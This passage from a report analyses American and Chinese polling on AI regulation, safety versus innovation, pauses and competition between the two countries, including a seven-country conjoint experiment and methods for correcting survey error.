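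None of the ten arguments mentioned China. The closest argument, that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand, appeared in another part of the survey, on an international ban on weapons that fire without human control. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities found the arguments against the ban convincing, including this one. Still, 74% supported the ban, down from 81% in 2024.

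The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how a short debate changes opinion. When the institute asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies, 68% were in favour and 9% against. After it gave one argument for each side, support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. The threat from China, which advocates of racing also cite, was here the argument for regulation, since the standards were meant to stop adversaries from stealing American technology.

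### Who pays for the poll

Many polls about AI come from organisations with a stake in the answer. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything by choosing a favourable question, wording it attractively or publishing only the polls it likes. The best check is to compare the sponsor's results with other pollsters' results on a similar question.

The AI Policy Institute publishes its polls as part of a campaign for regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) quotes an ally from the AI Policy Network who calls for AI legislation "now". Yet the institute's results on the basic choice are not unusually favourable to its cause. In January 2025, 73% of its respondents preferred safety mandates, 7% preferred no regulation and 20% were unsure. Also in 2025, Gallup and its pro-competition partner found that 80% preferred rules over speed and 9% preferred speed. Among people who picked a side,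 about nine in ten chose the cautious option in both polls.

The type of sample also seems to make little difference. *Trump and AI* (2026), a web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, asked whether people prioritised safety or innovation, and found 76% for safety and 12% for innovation. In May, 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation in a Fox News poll that interviewed 744 of its 1,002 voters by telephone. The telephone interviews may explain why Fox recorded so few undecided voters, since admitting to having no opinion is harder in conversation than on a screen.

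In 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' groups whose members could lose income to AI, commissioned a poll of Trump voters. According to Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025), 87% agreed both that developers should get artists' permission before training AI on their work and that guardrails should "protect people from being exploited". The question combined two ideas, mentioned no drawback and made disagreement sound like approval of exploitation. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, and 79% of Republicans still chose rules, so the majority does not depend on who sponsored the poll.

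The campaign's next poll found that guardrails were more popular than the view that leading China in technology is important (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). AP-NORC, which does not share the campaign's stake, also found that competition with China ranked well below human control of AI (Ortutay and Sanders).

Sponsors' conclusions can be less reliable than their data. Toscano and Stone (2026) wrote *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against blocking state AI laws. They showed voters a quotation from the White House adviser David Sacks, without naming him, that called for removing red tape and said to "do everything we can to help our companies win". Thirty-five percent agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% took neither side. Although more voters agreed than disagreed, Toscano and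 Stone conclude that Americans are generally sceptical of accelerating AI.

Sponsors with opposite aims find only minority support for speed when they make people choose. The conservative America's New Majority Project found 33% support after raising the threat of China. *AI Is Colliding with America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages to help Democrats, found 20%. It asked people to choose between help for displaced workers, even at the expense of company profits, and incentives to outcompete the world, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. The second option sounds unpleasant enough to explain much of the difference between the two polls.

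A full comparison would need polls by AI companies on the same choice, and this report has none. Sponsors probably influence the results more when a poll asks about a ban or a pause, because the alternative offered can turn minority support into majority support. When people are asked to choose between rules and speed, sponsors mostly affect the size of the majority.

### How much voters care

The case for a public mandate is weakest on salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In a July poll of 1,004 voters for the news outlet Puck, 2% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% named it second (*July 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). That combined total of 4% compares with 45% for the cost of living. AI's total was also 4% a month earlier (Puck, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026).

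AI was not a top issue in other polls either. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts considered AI the top priority for Congress in May 2026. When AP-NORC let people name problems in their own words in December 2025, AI did not make the top ten, and taxes came tenth with 13% (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025). Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin.

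The November 2026 elections did not change this order. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that economic issues were voters' main concern in NBC's exit polls. AI did figure in the elections through data centers. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own community. It also reports that in Ohio's Senate race, where data centers were a campaign issue, voters who opposed them backed the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown. But people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence of their views on racing or safety.

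People can hold firm opinions on issues they rank low. Only 2% of voters in Puck's July poll named abortion as one of the two biggest issues, and 2% named gun rights, yet many Americans have held firm views on both for decades. Rankings can also miss concern about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it may choose "jobs and the economy". Concern can also be widespread without ranking high. In September 2026, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But because few voters rank AI as a top issue, a politician who ignores the majority on it risks little at the next election.

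In early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but found that it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year.

Toscano and Stone tested more directly whether a position on AI could change votes. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and AI policy and asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support by favouring liability for AI companies that harm children. In strongly Republican states, Republican candidates lost support if they favoured blocking state AI laws. Random assignment makes the comparison between candidates fair, but people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the researchers advise caution about such answers. The experiment also focused voters on a single issue, which real campaigns rarely do.

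### Opinions formed on the spot

Political scientists have long suspected that many people form their answers to survey questions only when asked. In 1964, Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some subjects, people changed sides so haphazardly that Converse thought only a minority had real opinions and the rest answered as if at random. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued more charitably that people hold many half-formed and conflicting considerations, mostly picked up from politicians and the media, and answer according to whichever come to mind at that moment.

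Polls about AI are likely to draw many such answers. In Puck's July poll, 22% of voters were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration or foreign policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how adults expected AI to affect 13 areas, and they were most often unsure about competition with China (30%). On that competition, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect and 5% a positive one. Some of the 43% may have meant that the United States would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

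If Converse is right, unreliable answers are random and split about evenly between safety and speed. They can't produce a large majority, and they make the 80% majority for safety look smaller than it is. If a third of respondents chose at random, for example, they would add about 17 points to each side. An 80–20 result would then mean that, out of every 100 respondents, 63 of the 67 who didn't choose at random, or about 95%, prefer safety.

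If Zaller is right, the majority may be less firm than it looks. The word "safety" in a question makes people think of dangers, so those without a settled view will tend to choose caution. Mentioning China makes them think of a different danger, and some will lean the other way, as America's New Majority Project observed. A long campaign about the Chinese threat could then have a larger effect than a single survey question, unless the other side campaigned too.

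Annenberg's survey allows a version of Converse's test because it questioned the same 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. In the simplest form of Converse's model, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions, so about a third would have answered at random.

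That is probably too pessimistic. Even when people reported how often they had used AI in the past month, the correlation between their answers four months apart was only 0.66. Some people's habits will have changed in that time, and answers such as "a few times" and "many times" are easy to mix up. Opinions about AI's impact were almost as stable, which suggests that vague answer scales and real changes account for part of the movement in opinions too. Annenberg published no such correlation for its question about regulation.

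Ignorance of AI is unlikely to explain why most Americans support regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, across the seven countries they studied, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. People who used AI heavily were slightly less supportive than those who didn't use it, but clear majorities of both groups wanted more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users thought that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month.

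### What has changed since 2023

A majority of Americans have wanted slower AI development since at least 2023. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred slowing down, and in a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow down. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports regulation, cites both polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The polls used different questions and samples, so the six-point gap does not show a decline.

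Americans' answers about the current pace of AI barely changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% found the pace too fast in February, while 19% were content with it and 2% wanted it faster. The YouGov and AP-NORC results from May to September were all within two points of Pew's 63%. Blue Rose Research's figure from early 2026 was lower, at 57%. Several AI companies disclosed serious incidents over the summer, but the share who found the pace too fast did not visibly rise.

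Wording makes a large difference even within one firm's polls. Blue Rose Research found that 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% were optimistic about its future development. The most reliable evidence comes from organisations that asked the same question more than once.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for America? | 35% good, 34% bad (June 2023); 48% good, 28% bad (July 2025) | 39% good, 39% bad (March 2026) | Napolitan News Service |
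| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 44% more harm (April 2025) | 55% more harm (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Would you prefer a ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | 48% ban, 18% no regulation (January 2025) | 63% ban, 17% no regulation (June 2026) | AI Policy Institute |
| Should AI that makes important decisions pass a test first? | 81% yes (March 2024) | 79% yes (August 2025) | Program for Public Consultation |
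| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% yes (February–March 2026) | 68% yes (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Do you oppose new data centers in your area? | 49% yes (February–March 2026) | 61% yes (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Opinions of AI itself have swung much more than opinions about regulating it. Americans warmed to AI between 2023 and mid-2025 and then cooled, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes the same cooling in Quinnipiac's results. In the summer of 2025, 79% supported testing, within days of the poll in which people who thought AI was good for America outnumbered those who thought it was bad by 20 points. Many Americans evidently both liked the technology and wanted rules for it, so a return of optimism would not necessarily end the demand for rules.

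In the AI Policy Institute's polls, nearly all of the 15-point rise in support for a ban probably came from people who had been unsure. The share who were unsure fell from 34% to 20%, while support for having no regulation hardly changed. Part of the change may come from the sample, because the second poll covered likely voters, who tend to be more opinionated than other people. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban stayed almost the same, at 20% and then 21%.

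Annenberg's figures are easier to interpret because most of the same people answered both times. The share who wanted more regulation rose 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance, but opposition to local data centers rose almost 12 points, which is outside it. Americans' views on national regulation stayed about the same, while their views on a visible project near their homes changed quickly.

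### Whether the parties are moving apart

Zaller's theory also predicts that Republicans and Democrats will answer alike as long as politicians send no clear signals. Once party leaders take opposing positions, their most attentive supporters should follow them, and the gap between the parties should widen. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued in March that Trump's actions against state regulation had already clarified where each side stood.

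Repeated survey questions show no widening of the partisan gap so far. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By summer the figures were 80% and 58%, so the gap went from 24 points to 22, which could easily be chance. The gap on data centers narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15, as opposition grew in both parties.

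Over a longer period, the evidence is mixed on whether the partisan gap in concern about AI has reversed. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, 53% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. However, "very serious" is a stronger statement than "more concerned than excited". Gallup had also already found Democrats more supportive of rules than Republicans in 2025.

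Republicans have not clearly followed Trump in favoring speed. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought the president put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, close to the 80% and 10% among Democrats. Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's AI policy and 77% approved of his overall performance, a gap that arose mostly because 42% were unsure about the AI policy.

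Many voters do not yet connect the issue with a party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Either party could still win them over, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center pointed out when it published its spring results. The parties could also divide them, especially Republicans who want safety first and do not yet know their president's policy.

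## The same choices put to Americans and Chinese in one experiment

The polls so far cover only Americans. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. The other respondents lived in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lundgren and Tallberg published the results in July 2026.

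Americans clearly preferred regulation that protects people from AI over regulation that promotes innovation. Chinese respondents split almost evenly on that choice and cared more about having the government write the rules.

### One choice task

Respondents compared two imaginary proposals for regulating AI, chose the one they preferred, and then rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). One of the tasks offered these proposals:

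| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Someone who chose Proposal 1 might have wanted safety, government control or national rules, and a single answer can't show which. The experiment therefore varied the features at random, so that across all the tasks safety appeared equally often with government and with firms, and equally often at the national and international levels. If respondents chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the other two features could not explain the difference.

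Each respondent completed nine tasks, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with the areas in random order. A short introduction to each area gave arguments for and against the technology. For the workplace, these were productivity and economic growth on one side and job losses on the other. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered their main predictions in advance, including that people would favour safety over innovation.

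### What a 12-point gap means

The experiment's main measure is the marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, whatever the proposals' other features. Across the seven countries, respondents chose about 56% of proposals with a safety objective and 44% of those with an innovation objective, a gap of about 12 points. The gaps in favour of government over firms and of international over national rules were only about 3 points each.

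The twelve-point gap understates how strongly respondents favored safety when they had a choice about it, because in many tasks both proposals had the same objective. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals. The survey software never paired a proposal with an identical one, so seven remained for the second proposal, and three of those had the same objective as the first. The two proposals therefore shared an objective in 3/7 of the tasks, or about 43%. When both aimed at safety, respondents had to choose one and reject the other, which gives a choice rate of exactly 50% however much they valued safety.

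These ties pull the average towards 50%, and a little algebra removes them. If *s* is the share who chose safety in the tasks where the objectives differed, then

average choice rate for safety = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *s*)

An average choice rate of 56.3% implies that when people could choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety roughly 61% of the time. This figure is calculated from the published estimates and is not a result that Lundgren and Tallberg report.

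Researchers disagree about what such averages measure. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the usual estimate shows how a feature changes a proposal's chance of selection, but describes preferences poorly because it mixes them with unrelated effects of how the proposals are composed. Setting the ties aside brings the figure closer to a preference, but it is still a share of choices, not of people. The 61% could mean that 61% of respondents always chose safety, or that 22% always did while the other 78% ignored the objective and split evenly (22 + 39 = 61).

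### Why polls find larger majorities

Vigers and Lall reported that 80% of respondents in Gallup's 2025 survey favored rules over speed and 9% favored speed, a split of about 90 to 10 without the people who were unsure. The experiment's overall split was narrower, at 61 to 39. Including other countries explains little of the difference, because the experiment's American respondents still split only about 65 to 35.

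One reason is that the innovation proposals were easier to like than Gallup's fast option, which came with fewer safety rules. The experiment presented innovation as the purpose of a regulation and didn't mention any loss of safety. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents rated innovation proposals about 4.5 on average and safety proposals about 4.7, so many of them were choosing between two proposals they found acceptable.

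Unlike Gallup's question, the experiment also varied features other than the proposals' objectives. In three quarters of the tasks where the objectives differed, at least one other feature differed too. A respondent who wanted safety but distrusted technology firms could therefore reasonably choose a government proposal to promote innovation over a safety proposal from the firms.

People answer conjoint tasks less consistently than ordinary survey questions. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new American respondents and showed each person one of the tasks twice, a few moments apart. People made the same choice only about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. In a separate test, people gave the same answers to three ordinary questions 87% to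 97% of the time when asked again about a week later.

Clayton and colleagues also worked out how to correct for such mistakes. Suppose people report the opposite of their real preference with probability *e*. They will give the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so the chance of a match is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². A 75% match rate implies that *e* is about 15%. The share who really prefer safety is then

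corrected share = (observed share − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

Correcting for that error rate raises the share for safety across the seven countries from 61% to roughly two thirds, and the American share from 65% to about 71%. Lundgren and Tallberg did not repeat any tasks, so the true error rate in their survey is unknown. It may be lower than 15%, because their proposals had three features and most of the eight studies used six or more. The corrected American split is still well short of 90 to 10, so differences in what the two surveys asked probably explain more of the gap than careless answers do.

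### The Chinese and American results

The paper's supplement gives separate estimates for each country. For each feature, the table shows the gap in average choice rates and, in brackets, the split that gap implies where the two proposals differed on that feature.

| Preference | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 1.3 points (51–49) | 16.8 points (65–35) |
| Government over firms | 10.5 points (59–41) | 2.8 points (52–48) |
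| National over international rules | 4.0 points (54–46) | −0.4 points (50–50) |

The Chinese preference for safety is not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5%. The estimate becomes significant when Lundgren and Tallberg leave out the survey weights.

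The Chinese gap misses the 5% significance threshold, but the sample was large enough to rule out a large preference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points. The American gap is more than 15 points larger, which is about 15 times the standard error of the difference and too much to be explained by chance in who answered the survey.

The preference for safety was also weak in India, where the gap was 3 points and missed the 5% threshold. The gap was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. The Indian estimate is much less precise than the Chinese one because the Indian sample had few people with little education, and some of them received 17 times the average weight. This left the 2,060 interviews about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones. The Chinese and American weights varied little.

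Chinese respondents were evenly split between safety and innovation, but they still supported regulation. Asked whether AI requires regulation, they averaged 5.6 out of 7, the highest of the seven countries, compared with 5.4 in the United States. Part of that lead may come from a habit of choosing high numbers, since Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, education, income and attitudes to AI, the Chinese and American averages were practically the same.

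The two publics also agreed more about whole proposals than about single features. Adding up a country's estimates for each feature of a proposal predicts how often people there would choose it over another proposal drawn at random. A prediction of 50% means they like it as much as the average proposal.

| Proposal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, national | 58% | 60% |
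| Safety, government, international | 54% | 60% |
| Innovation, government, national | 57% | 43% |
| Safety, firms, international | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation, firms, national | 46% | 40% |

Respondents in both countries favored safety rules made by governments, but for different reasons. Chinese respondents liked them mainly because the government would make them, and liked government rules to promote innovation almost as much. Americans liked them mainly for the safety, and liked safety rules made by technology firms nearly as much.

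Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth driven by technology because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Optimism about AI is another possible reason. Across the seven countries, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, and Chinese respondents were the most likely to see an opportunity. But the comparison between optimists and pessimists pooled all the countries, so it can't show how much of the Chinese result comes from optimism. Some Chinese respondents may have preferred government over firms because they were reluctant to choose against the authorities in a survey.

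### AI in warfare

People might be most likely to support racing in military technology, where falling behind could mean losing a war. The survey came closest to this idea in its introduction to the warfare tasks, which described attack drones, automated defences and missile systems that need little or no human oversight. The introduction mentioned both the advantages they might bring on the battlefield and the concern that they could cause arms races.

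Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was no weaker in warfare, where the gap was 13.7 points, than in the workplace or policing, where it was about 12. Respondents also preferred international rules to national ones by 5 points in warfare, but by only about 2 in the other two areas. A 5-point gap implies a split of about 54 to 46 where the proposals differed.

Neither Chinese nor American respondents shared that enthusiasm for international rules on military AI. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans again showed no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was weak in warfare, as in the other two areas.

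"Safety" is a vague goal for a weapon, and a survey from the following month gives a better idea of what may have worried people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including about 1,000 each in China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much control they left to humans. In every country, people were least willing to support AI that applies lethal force entirely on its own. They distinguished much less between the other uses.

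In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as risky were keener on safety. Jungherr and colleagues had expected such people to be less supportive of military AI, but found them slightly more supportive, and suggest that some see it as a strategic necessity. The two results are compatible, because someone who considers AI dangerous may want strict rules for it and also want their own army to have it before an enemy does. That combination would be important in a race, but a correlation can't establish that people reason this way.

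### Inattentive respondents

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether respondents were reading carefully. A question about news sources included an instruction to ignore the question and select only radio and TikTok. About 61% of respondents passed overall, with rates of 69% in China and 57% in the United States.

Dropping everyone who failed the test made the preferences slightly stronger but did not substantially change the results. This suggests that most of them had still read the proposals, because if they had all chosen at random, dropping them would have raised the overall safety gap from about 12 points to about 21. The test was hard, and it is easier to miss an instruction in the middle of a long paragraph than to misread a table with three rows.

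Carelessness is a poor explanation for the even split in China. Chinese respondents passed the test more often than Americans, and they preferred government to firms by 59 to 41, which random answers would not produce. Even after correcting for the 15% error rate from Clayton and colleagues, the Chinese split on safety is only about 52 to 48.

Other checks found more signs of haste. Respondents chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time. This makes every preference look weaker but does not favour any feature, because each one appeared equally often on both sides. The order of the three areas also affected some answers. The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second area people saw than in the first, and the preference for international rules was 3 points stronger in the third. Those shifts are about as large as the overall preferences, so people may have been forming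 their views on these two features as they answered. The preference for safety did not change reliably with the order.

### No rival and no price

The respondents came from the opt-in panels of Dynata, a survey company. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education and then weighted the answers, but the Chinese sample was still more educated than the Chinese population. Before weighting, 46% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree or expected to get one. None received a weight below 0.75, so the weighted share was at least 34%, well above the share among all Chinese adults. This may have made the Chinese preference for safety look weaker than it is, since across the seven countries, highly educated professionals with high incomes leaned less towards safety than other respondents.

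The proposals were also abstract. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean a ban on autonomous weapons, a limit on facial recognition or a test for frontier AI, and respondents in the two countries may have pictured different things. The experiment shows what people wanted more of, which depends partly on whether they thought their own government already did enough.

The most important limitation on the question of racing is that no proposal mentioned a rival country or the consequences of falling behind one. Choosing a regulation to promote innovation did not mean accepting a particular danger or overtaking another country, so the even split in China is not evidence that half the public wants to race. The American result also does not show that people would choose safety if it let China take the lead. Polls that name China, such as the Fox News poll from the same month that Balara reported,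 are better evidence on that point.

The experiment could have tested this in both countries at once by adding a fourth feature to each proposal, stating whether the respondent's country would probably lead its main rival in AI or fall behind it. Comparing that feature's effect with that of safety would have shown how much safety people in each country would give up for a lead.

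## What surveys in China find and how candid the answers are

No published survey of the Chinese public appears to have asked people to choose between AI safety and a lead over the United States. Researchers have asked, in separate questions, whether to pause AI, whether to regulate it, whether it does more good than harm, and how threatening the rivalry with the United States is. Most respondents like AI, want the state to regulate it, and distrust American intentions. How much these answers reveal about the wider public depends on who took the surveys and whether they felt free to disagree with the government.

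### Pausing and regulating AI

The closest question to one about racing comes from a survey of students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) asked 1,028 of them whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in the development of large-scale AI systems. Forty-three percent opposed it, 35% supported it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Americans were much more supportive in 2023, the year an open letter from the Future of Life Institute made the idea famous. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on the wording, and at most 23% against.

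The students did not give their reasons for opposing a worldwide pause, so their opposition does not show that they wanted to race. China would not fall further behind if every country observed the pause, so a student could oppose it simply because it would delay useful technology. But students who thought American companies were ahead may have objected to a pause that preserved that lead, and others may have doubted that the United States would comply.

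Corvino and Li recruited the students through Treehole, an online platform that each university restricts to its current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. In a random sample of this size, the opponents' 8-point lead would count as real, because chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 5 points between two equally large camps. But students who volunteer for a survey about AI may differ from their classmates, and students at these two universities certainly differ from the rest of China. Their views are interesting mainly because many of them will have influential careers.

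The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked a Chinese sample a similar question and found less support for a pause. Twenty-seven percent supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and 6% supported pausing all research on large AI models. Corvino and Li report these results without the sample size or method. If the two figures are alternative answers to one question, about a third of the sample wanted a pause, close to the students' 35%. If they come from separate questions, the 6% presumably also supported the six-month pause, and the total was only 27%.

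Support for rules was far higher in both surveys. The Center for Long-Term AI found that 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Among the students, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. Since 43% of the students rejected a pause, at least 28% must have wanted regulation but rejected a pause (43 + 85 − 100).

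Neither question about rules mentioned a downside. Support would probably have been lower if they had mentioned one, as it was in Gallup's American survey. "Regulation" is also a broad word. China already has rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and a student who supports those rules may not want any limit on frontier AI.

### Benefits and dangers

Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. In a 2022 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans considered AI products and services more beneficial than harmful. By spring 2025 the Chinese figure had risen 9 points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which would make it 87%. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for the 2025 survey, an average of fewer than 800 per country. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83% of Chinese respondents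 were excited about AI and 77% expected it to improve the economy.

The size of the majority depends on the question. The consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and 69% of the Chinese respondents agreed that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post that quotes Vivian Wang of The New York Times, reports the same figure and gives 35% for Americans. Wording could explain part of the difference between this 69% and the 87% in the Ipsos survey, because "risks" may make people think of accidents, while Ipsos's word "drawbacks" suggests inconvenience. Both surveys show a wide gap between Chinese and American respondents.

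Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% did not. They also ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Americans put AI at the bottom of a similar list in 2023, so the low ranking alone doesn't distinguish the students from Americans.

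They may have been calm partly because many did not expect AI to become very powerful. Half thought it would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third thought it would not. When the Center for Long-Term AI surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields, 76% considered human-level or stronger AI achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. People who think the danger is decades away have little reason to want a pause. Those surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the answers may have changed because AI has advanced so much since then.

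The students were less relaxed than Americans about how AI would affect their own lives. Forty-nine percent worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults in a survey by the research institute Rethink Priorities that used the same wording. Leaving out students who were neutral or unsure raises their share only to 61%. People can evidently be optimistic about what AI will do for society and still be uneasy about their own prospects.

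### Rivalry with the United States

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) asked Chinese people to compare AI with other threats to their country. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) draws on 2,000 usable responses to an online survey in July and September 2025, with census-based quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated 17 threats from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows five of them.

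| Threat to China | Average rating | Rank among 17 | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 1 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 3 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 13 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 16 | 25% |

The published shares for each threat add up to nearly 103%, so the percentages may be a point or two too high. Still, clearly more respondents worried about being cut off from foreign technology than about losing control of AI. That would fit an argument for racing, but people who only want China to make its own chips would probably answer the same way.

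Uncontrolled AI still ranked above nuclear war, whereas the students had ranked nuclear war higher. But the students were judging the most likely causes of human extinction, while CISS asked about threats to China, and it is much easier to imagine nuclear war ending the human race than an AI accident doing so.

When CISS asked for the most important factor in relations with the United States, only 8% of respondents chose technological competition, while 52% chose economic and trade interests. But 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's development. People who believe that may see American calls to slow AI development as another attempt at containment, though CISS did not ask about this.

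CISS did mention a drawback of national power in one question, where 76 percent of respondents agreed that China could establish military bases overseas when necessary, even if that meant greater losses of people and property. Like Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, this one offered no alternative, which tends to produce agreement. Still, the result suggests that many respondents would accept some losses for a stronger China.

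Another 2025 survey, by the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, found more division over what China should do with its strength. *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Broomby, 2025) reports that 48% wanted China to share world leadership and 41% wanted it to be dominant. Only 17% regarded the United States as a friend, and 55% saw economic competition with it as a major threat. Broomby gives neither the sample size nor the method, so these figures deserve less weight than those from CISS.

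The Chicago Council also found that people who thought the United States was economically stronger were more likely to favour friendly cooperation, while those who thought China was stronger were more likely to favour limiting American power. If the same holds for AI, Chinese support for competing with the United States could grow as China catches up. The usual argument for racing rests on the opposite assumption, that fear of being behind makes people want to compete.

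### Why Chinese respondents are optimistic

The most common explanation is experience, since someone whose life has improved with each new technology can reasonably expect the same from AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, a magazine essay on the history behind Chinese attitudes to AI, points out that China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025. Millions of people went from cash to paying by phone without ever owning a credit card.

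Economic growth is consistent with some of the differences between countries. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 76% of people in Indonesia and 79% in India, which have also grown quickly, were excited about AI, compared with 36% in Australia. South Korea fits less well, because it has been rich for decades and 74% of its people were excited, though only 14% thought AI would improve the job market.

Asterisk argues that much of the apparent enthusiasm for AI is fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost their jobs in state companies because of market reforms, mostly in the industrial northeast, while the southern coast boomed. Many people concluded that nobody could stop such changes and that anyone who failed to adapt would get no help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic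 AI courses.

Someone with this mentality would call AI beneficial, use it daily and still dread it. This could explain why, in figures Asterisk cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI while 49% believed it would replace jobs. It also fits Ipsos's finding that 79% of Chinese respondents did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos surveyed.

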